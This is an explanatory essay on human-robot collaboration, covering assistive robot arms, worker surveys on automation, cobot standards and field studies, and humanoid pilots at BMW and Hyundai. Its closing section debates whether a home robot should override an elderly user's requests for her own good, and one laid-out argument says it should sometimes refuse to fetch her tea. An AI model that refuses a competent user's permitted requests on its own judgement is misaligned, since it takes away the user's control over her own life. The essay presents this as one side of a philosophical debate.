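The popcorn study probably overstates how common this attitude is. Everyone used the software first, so they had more practice by the time they did the whole task by joystick. The event attracts competitive people, and the participants had better use of their arms than typical owners of robot arms. But Collier and colleagues' experiment also suggests that control matters in itself. Their robot was programmed with the correct object to grasp, so it could not pursue the wrong goal, yet people still felt less agency as its share of control grew. People can feel less agency without being dissatisfied, though, and these participants rarely turned the help off.

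Distrust of wrong guesses better explains some of the other results. It fits the complaints about CASPER and the missing marshmallow, and the sharp fall in satisfaction when automatic control went badly in Kim and colleagues' study. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) shows that this distrust can change. People watched a robot pick up bottles, a can and a glass, and could intervene. Those who did not yet trust the robot were more likely to intervene on the risky objects. One version of the robot started with the glass, and another started with the bottles and left the glass until last. In a test with 20 people, the second version had no interventions on the can and 71% fewer on the glass than the first.

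But a correct guess about the goal isn't always enough. SAPS was given the goal and still annoyed people. One participant in Javdani and colleagues' grasping study sometimes pushed against movements that would have been right for the object they wanted. People can object to how a robot reaches for a cup even when it's the cup they want, so better goal inference would not remove every reason to take back control.

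It is also possible that people want help only with certain tasks. In *Towards Natural Language Environment* (2026), a study of people working with several robots, many participants preferred to assign the tasks themselves. Several would let robots handle repetitive actions or parts of a task, as long as a person directed the overall process. The contrast between grasping and feeding also supports this possibility.

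In the popcorn study, however, people did not agree on which steps to hand over. The seven who asked for help did so at different stages, from dispensing the kernels to putting on the lid. Some could not see past the arm, one was tired, one had tangled the arm and another did not want to spill food. One participant preferred the joystick but would use the computer when ill. Automating a fixed list of steps would not account for most of these reasons, because the same person may want to pour the kernels one day and have the robot do it the next.

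Unwelcome movements and badly timed help probably caused much of the dissatisfaction in these experiments. When people could adjust the assistance, they used it in most trials, which suggests that they did not mainly want to do everything themselves. But even a perfectly accurate robot would probably not satisfy everyone, because doing the task was part of what some of the veterans wanted. Control over one's own life may also be part of wellbeing.

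### Showing people the robot's guess

Some of Goldau and colleagues' participants distrusted the arm's suggestions and wished it would show which object it was aiming for. In *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy*, Hoegerman, Sagheb and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of showing people the robot's guess, displayed as a probability for each of three objects. In an online study, 25 people watched the start of an arm's movement, then chose whether to steer it or let it continue. They were significantly more likely to let it continue when they could see the probabilities. Ten people who used a real arm also steered it less with the display, and preferred having the display.

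The display made people more willing to give up control when the robot had the right goal and to intervene when it had the wrong one. Without a display, a person has to work out the robot's guess from its movement, which is difficult when a fork and a spoon are side by side.

Hoegerman and colleagues then changed how the robot interprets what people do. The usual model assumes that people want to get closer to their goal with little effort. The new one multiplies the cost of effort by the probability on the display:

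```
Without display:  cost = change in distance to goal + effort
With display:     cost = change in distance to goal + P(goal) × effort
```

Suppose someone wants the fork, and steering towards it takes 2 units of effort. If the display gives the fork 90%, that effort counts as 1.8, so the model predicts that the person will relax and let the robot carry on. If the display gives it 10%, the effort counts as only 0.2, and the model predicts that they will push the joystick. The robot can therefore treat letting go of the joystick as a sign that its guess is right. A further user study suggested that combining the display with the learning method worked better than using either alone.

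A robot that treats a lack of joystick input as agreement could make a new kind of mistake at home. If someone let go of the joystick because their hand was tired or the doorbell rang, the robot would become more confident in the goal on the display, and could carry on towards the wrong one while the person was looking away.

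## What do workers want robots to do?

Employers usually choose the robots their workers use, decide which tasks the robots will do and set their designed goal, such as more finished cars per shift. Workers may share that goal, but they also care about pay, back strain and job security. In surveys, workers who expect automation to make work safer and more comfortable outnumber those who expect the opposite, but workers are much less sure that it will raise their pay or protect their jobs.

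### Automation and augmentation

A machine automates a task if it does the whole task with little or no human involvement, and augments it if it helps a person who stays responsible for the work and makes the decisions. Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) define the terms this way for AI software in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, and the definitions also suit robots.

A single robot can do both. Take an imaginary worker who fits doors on a car assembly line:

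| Part of the job | Without the robot | With the robot | Effect on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting hinges and seals | The worker walks to the shelves | The robot brings them | Automation |
| Putting the door in position | The worker lifts it with a colleague | The robot takes the weight while the worker guides it | Augmentation |
| Bolting it on and checking the gap | The worker does this | The worker still does this | None |

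If the robot later learns to bolt on the door and check the gap, it will have automated most of the job. Hyundai plans a similar progression for Atlas, a humanoid made by its subsidiary Boston Dynamics. According to BGR's *Hyundai Union Is Fighting Humanoid Robots Joining The Workforce*, Atlas will only put parts in order for the assembly line in 2028, but Hyundai intends it to assemble components by 2030.

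The effect also depends on whose job it is. A robot that saves the door fitter a walk may replace a colleague whose whole job was collecting parts. *Automation from the Worker's Perspective* (Armstrong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) mentions another common usage, in which some people call a technology "augmenting" if it helps with frustrating or difficult tasks and "automating" if it takes over the core of someone's job. In that sense, the robot automates the colleague's work but augments the door fitter's, even when it collects parts entirely by itself.

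Workers may not see a robot as a helper even if their employer presents it as one. Armstrong and colleagues describe an aerospace manufacturer in Ohio that named its new robot, hoping workers would accept it as a "teammate". Some workers feared that it threatened the core of their role as machine operators. Others thought it wasn't much use, because it often stopped and they could load parts faster themselves.

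### What workers in nine countries expect

Armstrong and colleagues surveyed more than 9,000 workers in January 2024 through the polling company Ipsos. Amazon, which uses large numbers of robots in its warehouses, sponsored the survey. The researchers say they designed it and carried out the research independently.

Workers rated how automation and new technology affect aspects of their work, from 1 (negative) to 5 (positive). Each net score in the table is the percentage of workers who answered 4 or 5 minus the percentage who answered 1 or 2.

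| Country | Safety and comfort | Pay | Autonomy | Job security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 32 | 4 | 23 | 1 |
| France | 29 | 5 | 16 | 9 |
| Germany | 33 | 10 | 20 | 11 |
| Italy | 46 | 18 | 40 | 14 |
| Japan | 34 | 7 | 16 | 2 |
| Poland | 48 | 17 | 25 | 49 |
| Spain | 37 | 13 | 30 | 20 |
| United Kingdom | 29 | 3 | 19 | 1 |
| United States | 30 | −1 | 14 | −5 |

Autonomy here means workers' control over what they do at work and when. Poland's score for job security is more than twice the next highest and may be an error. A score near zero could mean that workers disagree or that most of them expect no effect.

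Workers in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, which have strong social safety nets, were more hopeful about job security than those in Australia, Britain and the United States. People may worry less about a robot if losing their job would do them less harm. But after Armstrong and colleagues accounted for differences in workers' tasks, attitudes and employers, living in one of the first four countries no longer made a significant difference.

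The survey is only indirect evidence about robots. The question covered new technology in general, which many people would take to mean software, and about 80% of the respondents had office jobs. People in operations, production and warehouse jobs are more likely to work beside a robot, and their answers varied with the kind of work they did. Those who did mostly routine tasks and little complex problem solving had net scores of 7 for autonomy and −6 for job security. Those who did mostly complex problem solving and little routine work had net scores of 24 and 12. So it may matter to the door fitter whether working with the robot still involves solving problems.

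Workers who felt valued by their employer were more positive about automation, by about 0.09 points on the five-point scale after adjusting for other factors. Satisfied workers and those whose employers often invested in their safety and comfort were also more positive. These differences are small, and they don't show that treating people well improves their view of robots, because cheerful people may give higher ratings to both their employer and new machines.

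Workers whose companies already used robots or AI were more positive as well. Experience may have reassured them, but optimists may also be more likely to take such jobs.

### Humanoids and robot arms

The survey also showed each worker pictures of two machines of the same type, one with a playful design and one that looked more like a machine. The two types of robot most relevant to a shared workstation were humanoids and arms:

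| Machine | Would be interested in training to use it | Believe it will displace jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Pepper (playful humanoid) | 47.0% | 56.9% |
| Phoenix (machine-like humanoid) | 44.2% | 58.1% |
| DOBOT (playful arm) | 46.5% | 46.5% |
| SZGH (machine-like arm) | 43.9% | 51.6% |

Workers were about equally interested in learning to use either type, but more of them expected humanoids to displace jobs. A human shape may suggest that a robot can do everything a person does, but a fixed arm can also fully replace a worker whose only job is loading one machine.

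Workers' preferences about appearance depended on the workplace. They thought the playful humanoid would be more helpful in a restaurant and the machine-like robot more helpful on a construction site. The newer survey that Hexagon commissioned covered adults whether or not they worked. In that survey, 28% preferred machine-like robots and 22% preferred human-like ones, so about half had neither preference (Hexagon, *People want robots in warehouses and factories not hospitals or schools*, 2026).

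### A bonus or a say

Employers who want workers to welcome a robot could pay them more for using it well or ask for their advice. Armstrong and colleagues tested both approaches in an experiment within their survey. They asked workers to imagine that their employer was about to introduce a technology called Alpha, which would help them do their core work faster and more reliably. They then assigned each person at random to one of three versions of the story:

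| Version | Before the discussion | The employer's reply at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The employer has already made a plan for introducing Alpha | More details will follow |
| Worker input | The employer asks for feedback on how best to fit Alpha into people's work | Managers will collect each person's feedback and use it in the plan |
| Bonus | The employer will give people incentives to use Alpha to perform better | People who become more efficient can earn a higher bonus |

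In between, all participants read the same four comments from imaginary colleagues. One worried about job cuts, one thought the company might grow and hire more people, and one claimed to know the job better than management. The fourth said they would support Alpha if it automated only the 20% of the job they hated. Participants then rated how Alpha would affect their own work.

The control group's average rating was 3.20 out of 5. The offer of a bonus raised this by a statistically significant 0.05 points. The promise of worker input lowered it by 0.03 points, which was not statistically significant. With about 3,000 people in each group, the experiment could detect very small effects, so the researchers probably did not miss a large benefit from the written promise.

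Unsurprisingly, people who read about a bonus expected better pay, but they were also more hopeful about job security. Based on the paper's figures, about 27% of the control group expected Alpha to improve their job security, compared with just under 30% of the bonus group. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that a bonus may make a company look healthy and willing to invest in its staff. But the improvement was so small that a bonus is unlikely to win over many opponents.

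The result for worker input seems to conflict with earlier research. Armstrong and colleagues cite sociology and management studies which found that workers and firms can both benefit when unions or other representatives help decide how to use a technology. Workers get changes they prefer, and their support for the technology may make the firm more productive.

Both findings can be true, because giving workers a say can help by changing the technology. The door fitter might point out that the robot holds the door too high for shorter colleagues. If engineers lower it, everyone's shoulders benefit, including those of workers who never believed management would listen. The experiment measured only what people expected after reading a promise. The participants gave no advice, and Alpha did not change.

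People may also have thought the promise was empty, because it offered them influence over how the employer introduced Alpha but no power to refuse it. Armstrong and colleagues suggest instead that only a small group of workers cares about having input. This seems less convincing, because 57% of the Americans in their survey rated control over their work as important to enjoying it, compared with 70% for pay.

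In January 2026, Hyundai's union in South Korea declared that no robot would enter the factory floor without an agreement between the company and its workers, according to The Korea Herald's *Hyundai Motor's humanoid push meets labor wall*. The union calculated that covering one position around the clock takes three workers, who together cost about 300 million won a year. An Atlas robot costs about 200 million won, plus 14 million won a year for maintenance, according to industry estimates. If it could do the work of all three workers, it would pay for itself in roughly eight months. A researcher quoted by The Korea Herald thought Atlas would take at least four to five years to become really usable in a factory, and much longer to earn back its cost.

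By June, the union was ready to use a possible strike to win job protections (Lee, 2026, *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment*). Hyundai replied in July that the union's current demands were about pay and working conditions, and that the first Atlas robots would go only to its American plant (Darth Sahara, 2026, *Hyundai заявила, что внедрение гуманоидных роботов не связано с бастующими рабочими*). The company settled with the strikers in August (Carscoops, 2026, *Hyundai Settles With Striking Workers Worried Robots Will Take Their Jobs*). Because the dispute also involved pay, it isn't clear how many strikers were mainly worried about robots.

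Workers' opposition can also fade. The Korea Herald reports that the same union fiercely opposed "smart factory" technology in 2014, and that Hyundai now uses it throughout its operations. That could mean the workers came to like it, or only that they failed to stop it.

### Which tasks workers want AI to take over

Two further studies asked more detailed questions, but about AI in general rather than robots. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) recorded what 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations want from AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks. Its database, WORKBank, covers 844 tasks that people can do on a computer, and the study explicitly excludes physical robots from its definition of an agent.

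Workers rated only tasks they had done themselves. They first considered how much they enjoyed the task and how worried they would be about losing their job. For the main question, they rated how much they would want an AI to do the task for them if it could do so completely, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely").

The average rating was above 3 for 46.1% of the tasks. A 3 meant "moderately", so many of these wishes were mild, though Shao and colleagues call this a positive attitude. Only about 7% of tasks averaged 4 ("a lot") or more. For ratings of at least 3, the reason people chose most often was to free up time for more valuable work (69%).

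| Workers most wanted AI to do | Average | Workers least wanted AI to do | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule appointments with clients (tax preparers) | 5.00 | Trace customers' lost baggage (ticket agents) | 1.50 |
| Maintain files about emergency calls (emergency dispatchers) | 4.67 | Contact possible suppliers about materials (logistics analysts) | 1.50 |
| Correct earlier errors in pay (payroll clerks) | 4.60 | Write stories, articles and newsletters (editors) | 1.60 |

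As one would expect, workers tended to want less automation of tasks they enjoyed (a correlation of −0.28) and of tasks where they feared for their jobs (−0.22). But the ranking of individual tasks is unreliable. After accounting for workers' backgrounds and attitudes, only about 5% of the remaining variation in ratings was between tasks, and the rest was mostly disagreement between people rating the same task.

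With about eight ratings per task, disagreement of that size would typically shift a task's average by about 0.4 points. The real differences between tasks are typically only about 0.26 points. A company that built a scheduling tool for tax preparers because scheduling topped the list might find that the next ten wanted to call their clients themselves.

Workers also rated how much collaboration with AI a task would need. An equal partnership was the most common answer in 47 of the 104 occupations. For 47.5% of tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than AI experts thought necessary. The experts were judging AI as it was in early 2025, so the difference may well be larger now.

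### What workers and developers want AI to be like

Ranjit and colleagues compared what 202 workers wanted from AI with what 197 developers would build. Both groups considered the same 171 computer tasks and rated an AI system on 12 traits, such as whether it should be straightforward or polite. The developers came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies. Most worked in software, data or IT, and some may have used AI tools more than they designed them.

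Ranjit and colleagues report that workers want AI to be straightforward, tolerant and practical, while developers aim for polite, strict and imaginative systems. These headline results come from ratings of 10,131 tasks that GPT-4o, a language model, produced by playing the part of workers and developers. The people's own ratings of the 171 tasks give a somewhat different picture:

| Trait | Average gap between workers and developers (points) |
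|---|---|
| Explainable or fast | 1.37 |
| Straightforward or polite | 1.21 |
| Tolerant or strict | 1.06 |
| Practical or imaginative | 0.87 |
| Simple or comprehensive | 0.82 |

Workers and developers disagree about politeness in both sets of ratings, with workers preferring a more straightforward system. Their disagreement about imagination is much less certain, because it was among the smallest gaps in the human ratings. All of these gaps are inflated because Ranjit and colleagues averaged the size of the difference on each task, ignoring its direction, and some tasks had as few as three raters from each group. Even if workers and developers wanted exactly the same thing on average, chance would produce gaps well above zero.

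If the preference for straightforward systems is real, a preference gap could arise at work when a developer sees courtesy as part of good service but an engineer with a faulty machine wants a short list of things to check.

### What carries over to robots

Workers are probably reluctant to give up enjoyable physical tasks too. The survey of household chores found a similar, fairly weak link between unhappiness and wanting a robot. A carpenter might be glad to have a robot carry timber but still want to cut the joints.

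WORKBank is a poor guide to how much people want help with heavy work, because the six reasons workers could choose for wanting automation did not include pain, injury or physical strain. These may be the best reasons to want a robot. In the Hexagon survey, 68% of adults preferred a robot to a human for lifting and moving heavy items, and 52% for monitoring hazards. The workers that Armstrong and colleagues surveyed were far more positive about safety and comfort than about pay.

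A preference for plain communication could matter even more on a factory floor. When a robot is about to swing a car door around, a warning light or a single word is more useful than a courteous sentence. But neither study of AI covered how fast a machine should move, how close it should come or who should step aside, and a door fitter may care more about these questions than about whether the robot is polite.

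The wish for an equal partnership is the hardest result to apply to robots. Someone who works with AI software can usually read its draft when they have time and throw it away if it's bad. The door fitter has to respond while the robot is moving and the next car is coming, and can't easily undo a badly fitted door. Workers who want to collaborate with software may therefore prefer a robot that does its part of the job somewhere else.

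## Do collaborative robots work with people towards a common goal?

Most cobots work near people but do little with them. In the factories researchers have studied, workers usually load the robot, press start and wait for it to finish. Such a robot can still count as collaborative because the definition that matters most in industry covers safety but not goals.

### Two definitions of a cobot

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes safety standards for industrial robots. ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Collaborative robots* (2016) defines "collaborative operation" as a state in which a purposely designed robot system and an operator work in a shared workspace. There are four ways to protect the operator:

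- The robot stops and stays still while a person is in the space.
- The person guides the robot by hand.
- The robot slows down or stops as a person comes closer.
- The robot's power and force stay low enough that contact does not injure anyone.

The other definition comes from a US government funding programme, the National Science Foundation's *National Robotics Initiative 2.0*. It defines a "co-robot" by its purpose, which is mainly to pursue a goal together with people or other robots. Ideally, the co-robot is an "adaptable partner" that improves the team's performance even when its own role, its teammates or the team's goals change.

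A robot can meet the first definition and fail the second, because it can keep contact safe by controlling force, speed and distance, without any information about what the person is trying to do. Suppose a robot holds car doors for an assembly worker and stops whenever it touches someone. One morning the front doors arrive late, so the worker decides to fit the rear ones first. If the robot keeps waiting for front doors, it is safe but doesn't help with the new plan. A partner would switch to rear doors, or at least ask.

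Whether a robot is a partner may have nothing to do with physical contact or how hard it could hit someone. The National Science Foundation suggests that a rover that leads a group of astronauts, warning them of hazards or carrying their supplies, may be a co-robot, while a rover on Mars that only exchanges instructions and data with people on Earth may not be.

ISO has since dropped the term "collaborative robot". Under its *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), only an application can be collaborative, which includes the robot's tool, the objects it handles and its program. This makes sense because an arm that is safe while holding a sponge may be dangerous while holding a knife. Manufacturing Dive reports that the American standard has made the same change. *Behind the ISO 10218 series safety standards updates in 2025* (2026), by IDEC, which sells automation equipment, quotes the new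 definition of a collaborative task: a part of the robot's sequence during which the robot application and the operators are in the same safeguarded space.

The new wording makes the safety rules more precise but no closer to the idea of a common goal. A draft of ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2025) still defines collaboration between a person and a robot as working within the same space. The draft requires more of robots that cooperate with each other, which have to exchange information so that their movements work together to accomplish the task.

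### Start, stop and wait

For *Collaborative or Simply Uncaged?* (2020), Michaelis, Siebert-Evenstone and colleagues interviewed nine manufacturing experts about how companies use cobots. Most uses the experts described involved only simple interactions, such as pressing start and stop buttons. Companies seldom moved a cobot from one job to another, although this flexibility is a selling point. The experts thought people would need traditional robotics skills to work with cobots more collaboratively.

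Nine interviews cannot show how common this is, but a larger study found similar evidence. For *Working with Bounded Collaboration*, Cheon, Schneiders and Skov (2022) analysed 115 customer stories from the websites of two robot makers, covering companies in 29 countries. They also interviewed 14 people and visited two Danish manufacturers. A project engineer at one manufacturer said most of its cobots ended up standing alone and handling parts, which an ordinary industrial robot could have done. A manager at a cobot maker said most customers understand "collaborative" to mean a robot without a fence.

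Cheon and colleagues call what they found "bounded collaboration", meaning that the collaboration people expected from the technology appears only in part. It takes four forms:

| Form | Example from the study |
|---|---|
| Collaboration is mostly a symbol | A managing director emphasised "cooperation" from the start to calm employees' fears |
| It is hard to tell from ordinary machine work | Workers set up the robot and check the first few parts, much as they did with older machines |
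| It happens now and then, on side tasks | An operator steps in to fix a fault in 20 seconds, where a fenced robot would take two minutes |
| Space and speed limit it | A robot slows down when an employee crosses striped lines on the floor, and speeds up when they leave |

The last form gives employers a reason to keep people and cobots apart. If a robot slows down whenever someone comes near, each visit reduces output. An employer who wants more finished parts will want workers to stay behind the lines, even though the safety system is meant to let them cross.

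In most of these cases the robot responds to where a person is, but the person does nearly all the adjusting to the work. This falls well short of the mutual responsiveness that philosophers expect of joint activity. Cheon and colleagues compare this arrangement to driving with cruise control, where the car adapts to some changes in its surroundings while the driver keeps watch. Existing machines can support closer collaboration, as when a cobot turns an object while a worker fastens screws into it.

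The customer stories are marketing, so robot makers had good reason to include examples of close teamwork. If few customers described any, it was probably rare. The stories are much weaker evidence of what workers think, because they mostly quote managers. Only two of the 14 interviewees were production workers, and company managers arranged the interviews. Cheon and colleagues doubt that the managers' involvement made workers hold back, because Danish workplaces have flat hierarchies. That may be true of the two workers they met, but most of the companies in the customer stories were in other countries.

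### The employer's goal and the worker's

A robot that serves an employer's goal may also benefit workers, but for different reasons. One of the Danish manufacturers, a firm with fewer than 50 employees, bends metal profiles into rings and uses a cobot to weld them. Luke (a pseudonym), a production worker there, said that people who weld by hand sit in the smoke even when an extractor is running. With the cobot, they start the weld, leave the cabin and come back when the air has cleared.

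Here the two goals coincide, since the company gets its rings and the workers breathe fewer fumes. Making the job easier may also benefit both sides. A manager at the same firm said that a 63-year-old employee had decided to work two more years because of the robot. The firm keeps an experienced worker, and his job is less of a burden, although only the manager's account of his reasons is given.

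The same robot also changed the job of Margot, a trained welder. She used to place four curved pieces on a round table, clamp them, weld them at regular intervals while turning the table by hand, and lift off the finished ring. She still loads and clamps the pieces, but then she steps behind a curtain, checks the settings on a tablet, presses start and waits 60 to 90 seconds while the robot welds. Cheon and colleagues describe this as a change from welder to robot supporter, and argue that dividing a job in this way can make workers lose their identity.

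The employer's and welder's goals could plausibly conflict here. The employer wants sound welds, whether a person or a robot makes them, while a welder may also want to be the one who makes them. Welding a good seam takes skill, because air holes inside the metal weaken the seam. A production head at another company said that anyone who can use a smartphone can operate a cobot. That is convenient for an employer who has trouble finding welders, but a welder could reasonably worry that it makes their training less valuable.

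However, the loss of identity is mainly the researchers' interpretation. They report that production workers liked and took pride in their new tasks, and that titles such as "robot operator" seemed to matter to people. Companies often called the new tasks "higher value" or "more exciting". Cheon and colleagues ask who gets this value, and suggest that workers may get a less stressful day with more short breaks while the company gets much higher output.

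Workers' enthusiasm is also hard to interpret because of how companies introduced the robots. Several companies asked for volunteers to learn about cobots before the machines arrived, then relied on them as "ambassadors" to their colleagues. The volunteers were usually already keen on new technology. One project engineer valued having workers "on my side of the table" because they could spread positive messages on the shop floor. Involving workers early can improve a robot's design, but here it mainly served to win support for a decision management had made.

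### The same robot on two hospital wards

Whether a robot helps can depend on how busy the people around it are. For *Robots in Organizations* (2008), Mutlu and Forlizzi studied an autonomous delivery robot in a hospital. According to Cheon and colleagues' summary, staff on the post-partum ward, which cares for mothers after birth, found the robot very helpful and began to depend on it, while staff on the medical ward felt that they were helping the robot.

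The robots on both wards were designed with the same goal, but the staff's work differed. The post-partum ward was happy and relaxed, and few tasks were urgent, so staff could deal with the robot when it arrived. The medical ward was more intense, and its seriously ill patients often needed treatment quickly, so interruptions were much harder to handle.

Suppose a delivery robot saves a nurse a five-minute walk on each trip but takes one minute of attention when it arrives. The nurse gains four minutes on a quiet ward, but on a busy one the robot may arrive while a patient is struggling to breathe. Saving five minutes at some other time would not make up for that interruption. A hospital that only added up the minutes would conclude that the robot helped both wards equally.

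The robot was therefore serving one of the medical staff's goals, since they presumably wanted supplies too. But that goal conflicted with a more important one, giving patients their full attention. The staff might have preferred a robot that could wait outside until someone was free, though a late delivery could also cause problems.

How people see a robot also depends on how closely they work with it. Cheon and colleagues cite Sauppé and Mutlu's study of three factories that used Baxter, a robot with a pair of eyes on a screen. Operators who used it every day treated it a little like a person, and could say it was having a "bad day". Maintenance staff and managers saw it as equipment. A manager who calls such a robot a teammate may be expressing the operators' attitude rather than their own.

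### BMW's humanoid

The field studies by Michaelis and colleagues and by Cheon and colleagues are now several years old, and robots have become much more capable. In 2025, the carmaker BMW tried out the humanoid robot Figure 02 at its plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. The robot took sheet metal parts and positioned them for welding, a task that BMW Group describes as physically exhausting and demanding in speed and accuracy.

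The company's figures for the pilot are:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Length of the pilot | 10 months |
| Shifts | 10 hours, Monday to Friday |
| Operating time | About 1,250 hours |
| Parts moved | More than 90,000 |
| Steps walked | About 1.2 million |
| Cars whose production it supported | More than 30,000 BMW X3s |

This works out at about 72 parts an hour, or one every 50 seconds, and about three parts per car. But 1,250 hours is only 125 full shifts, enough to cover a little over half of the weekdays in ten months. The robot may have worked shorter shifts at first, or the total may leave out waiting time. Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* describes a period of testing before the robot ran full-time on an active assembly line, which fits the first explanation.

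The pilot is good evidence that a humanoid can do a repetitive factory job for months, but it provides little evidence of teamwork. BMW Group involved occupational safety staff early on and concluded that humanoids can safely perform precise, repetitive steps. The Next Web (2026) reports that lessons from the pilot included revised safety protocols with additional barriers. If such barriers keep people out of the robot's space while it works, its task is not collaborative even in ISO's sense, and the humanoid may work further from people than a simple arm without a fence.

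BMW nevertheless uses the language of partnership. BMW Group's *Leipzig debut* (2026), which announces a pilot with another humanoid in Germany, calls such a robot "a team member that never tires". The company's stated aim is more modest. Torka says in *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production* that humanoids are most promising for monotonous, physically demanding or safety-critical work, and that BMW wants to protect its employees, use them "most effectively" and improve workplaces. Most employees would also want to be protected from exhausting work, but using them "most effectively" could mean more interesting work or a faster pace.

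The next robot at Spartanburg, Figure 03, will have a job that depends more on people. Parts arrive unsorted in large containers, and the robot will place them in order on a trolley, which an automated vehicle will take to the assembly workers. The robot and the workers will contribute to the same car, so this arrangement comes closer to a common goal than that of many uncaged cobots, even though those cobots stand nearer to people. It still looks more like a supply chain than a partnership, because somebody has to make sure the robot's plan changes if a worker falls behind or needs a different part.

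Figure 03 can also hold spoken conversations, which might make such changes easier. A worker could tell it that a part was damaged and ask for another. To be a partner, though, the robot would also need permission to depart from the planned sequence, and BMW decides how much freedom it has.

Safety is still one of technical experts' main concerns about collaborative robots (cobots). *Integrating collaborative robots in manufacturing, logistics, and agriculture* (2024) surveyed 31 of these experts in nine European countries. They generally viewed cobots positively and had moderate to high trust in them. For vehicle assembly, they stressed that cobots need to work well with exoskeletons, wearable devices that support a worker's body, so that the system can predict and prevent collisions. The respondents were automation and robotics specialists, so their trust does not show that assembly workers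 trust cobots too.

### Meaning and control after the robot arrives

A robot can make a job more or less meaningful, depending on which tasks are left to the worker. At the Danish manufacturer, Luke also uses a robot to cut metal. He starts the burner and the robot, waits while it cuts, then turns it off and removes the pieces. In one of the customer stories, an operator with no background in robotics took a three-day course and now programs the robot and inspects its welds. He said the work had become less monotonous. Both robots have taken over manual work, but this operator has more control than Luke over what his robot does.

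An application engineer interviewed by Cheon and colleagues saw users' control over cobots as the most collaborative thing about them. She contrasted cobots with phones, whose makers decide how people can use them, and said that because cobots are easy to program, their users have power over them. That is true only if the employer lets workers change the program. Where workers just press start, easy programming mainly gives power to whoever sets up the robot.

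In some of the new roles, workers in the customer stories monitored robots while supervisors monitored the workers, which Cheon and colleagues call a "monitoring cascade". Workers who no longer do the main task may lose the skill to do it, which would matter if the robot broke down or a customer wanted an unusual weld. But they may gain other skills. Operators in the study trained their colleagues and had to understand the whole production process, so some expertise moved from individuals to the group.

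Employees' satisfaction is a poor measure of whether a job has kept its substance. In a hospital study by Beane (2020), cited by Cheon and colleagues, robots mostly made the hospital look modern and had little practical value, yet employees became more satisfied. People can enjoy working near an impressive machine even if it doesn't help much, and the feeling may fade.

*Integrating collaborative robots in manufacturing, logistics, and agriculture* cites research by Paliga (2023), who found that people whose work with a cobot was fluent and well coordinated had better job performance and satisfaction, whatever their workload. The link could run both ways, since satisfied workers may put more effort into working smoothly with a robot. Still, the finding suggests that employers have something to gain from collaboration that goes beyond starting and stopping.

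Before buying a robot, an employer can protect meaningful work by asking workers which tasks they want to give up. Cheon and colleagues cite research with assembly-line workers by Welfare and colleagues, who recommend basing this choice on the views of workers instead of managers. Their reason is that people may be more willing to work with a robot that takes over tedious tasks. In Margot's job, the obvious task to give up would have been the clamping, which is repetitive. She would then have kept the welding, which is the most skilled part of her work but also the least healthy, because it produces the fumes.

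## Should a robot serve what its user wants or what is good for the user?

Margot might have wanted to keep the welding even though the fumes were bad for her. At home, too, what people want can differ from what is good for them.

Suppose Ruth, who is 82 and lives alone, gets a robot that can fetch anything in her flat. Before it arrived, she walked to the kitchen, the bedroom or the front door about 30 times a day. Her physiotherapist says this walking keeps her legs strong enough for the stairs. But her knees ache, and she would rather ask the robot to bring her tea. If the robot does everything she asks, she might no longer be able to manage the stairs a year later.

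### The argument for doing what she asks

The argument for following Ruth's preferences runs like this:

1. Ruth knows better than a robot how much her knees, her comfort and her strength matter to her.
2. A competent adult is entitled to make choices whose main risks fall on herself.
3. A helper should therefore do what she asks, unless it would harm someone else.
4. Ruth asks for tea, so the robot should bring it.

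Ruth is entitled to decide even if she is wrong about her legs. Nobody has the authority to overrule her as a parent may overrule a child about bedtime.

The main objection is that the robot may help create the preference it satisfies. Each day that the robot fetches things for Ruth, walking becomes a little harder for her, so after six months she wants more fetching than she did at the start. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out that people's preferences adapt to what is available to them, and that a system serving their current preferences may shift those preferences in undesirable ways.

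A defender could reply that the robot should follow Ruth's informed preferences, or what she would want if she knew the consequences. It would tell her what the physiotherapist said, then bring the tea if she still wanted it. This helps if she lacked a fact. But after a year indoors she may sincerely care less about going out, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that when someone's values really change, the new preferences need not be any better informed than the old ones. The defender can still argue that Ruth is entitled to choose. That seems enough to justify bringing one cup of tea, but it seems a weaker justification for a robot that makes 900 short walks a month in her place.

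### The argument for doing what is good for her

The opposing argument starts from the purpose of a helper:

1. A household robot is there to make its user's life go better.
2. People sometimes want things that make their lives go worse, and Ruth would be worse off if she lost the use of the stairs.
3. The robot can recognise when this is happening.
4. It should therefore sometimes leave the tea in the kitchen.

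People's wishes are an imperfect guide to what is good for them, since they tend to want robots to do the activities they find unpleasant, regardless of the effect on their health. But the robot's judgement may be worse. Its count of Ruth's steps would not show that she feels dizzy today or plans to walk to her sister's this afternoon. If the robot left her to walk to the kitchen and she fell, the walk would have done her more harm than good. Advice from her physiotherapist would help, and the robot could fetch things for her whenever it was unsure.

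A deeper objection is that control over one's own life is part of living well, and more information would not answer it. Some people in the robot-arm experiments kept the joystick even though it was harder work. A robot that withheld Ruth's tea to protect her wellbeing would damage part of that wellbeing by taking away some of her control.

The best reply is that the robot rarely has to refuse Ruth to serve her wellbeing. It could tell her the tea is ready, offer to carry it while she walks alongside, and bring it to her if she says no. Ruth could also decide in advance that the robot should fetch drinks only after six in the evening. She would have to be able to cancel that rule, or the robot would still be refusing her.

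On most evenings, the robot would then behave the same way under either argument. The arguments still conflict if Ruth has heard the advice and wants everything fetched anyway. The robot would stop mentioning the advice if her preferences took priority, but keep trying to persuade her if her wellbeing did.

### Needs, desires and design choices

Serving Ruth's wellbeing requires some account of what wellbeing consists of. Janssen and Schadenberg (2024), in *A Psychological Need-Fulfillment Perspective for Designing Social Robots that Support Well-Being*, base theirs on self-determination theory, a psychological theory of motivation. According to the theory, everyone has three basic needs:

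- **Autonomy** is acting by choice, in ways one endorses.
- **Competence** is feeling effective and able to achieve what one sets out to do.
- **Relatedness** is feeling connected to others, caring for them and being cared for.

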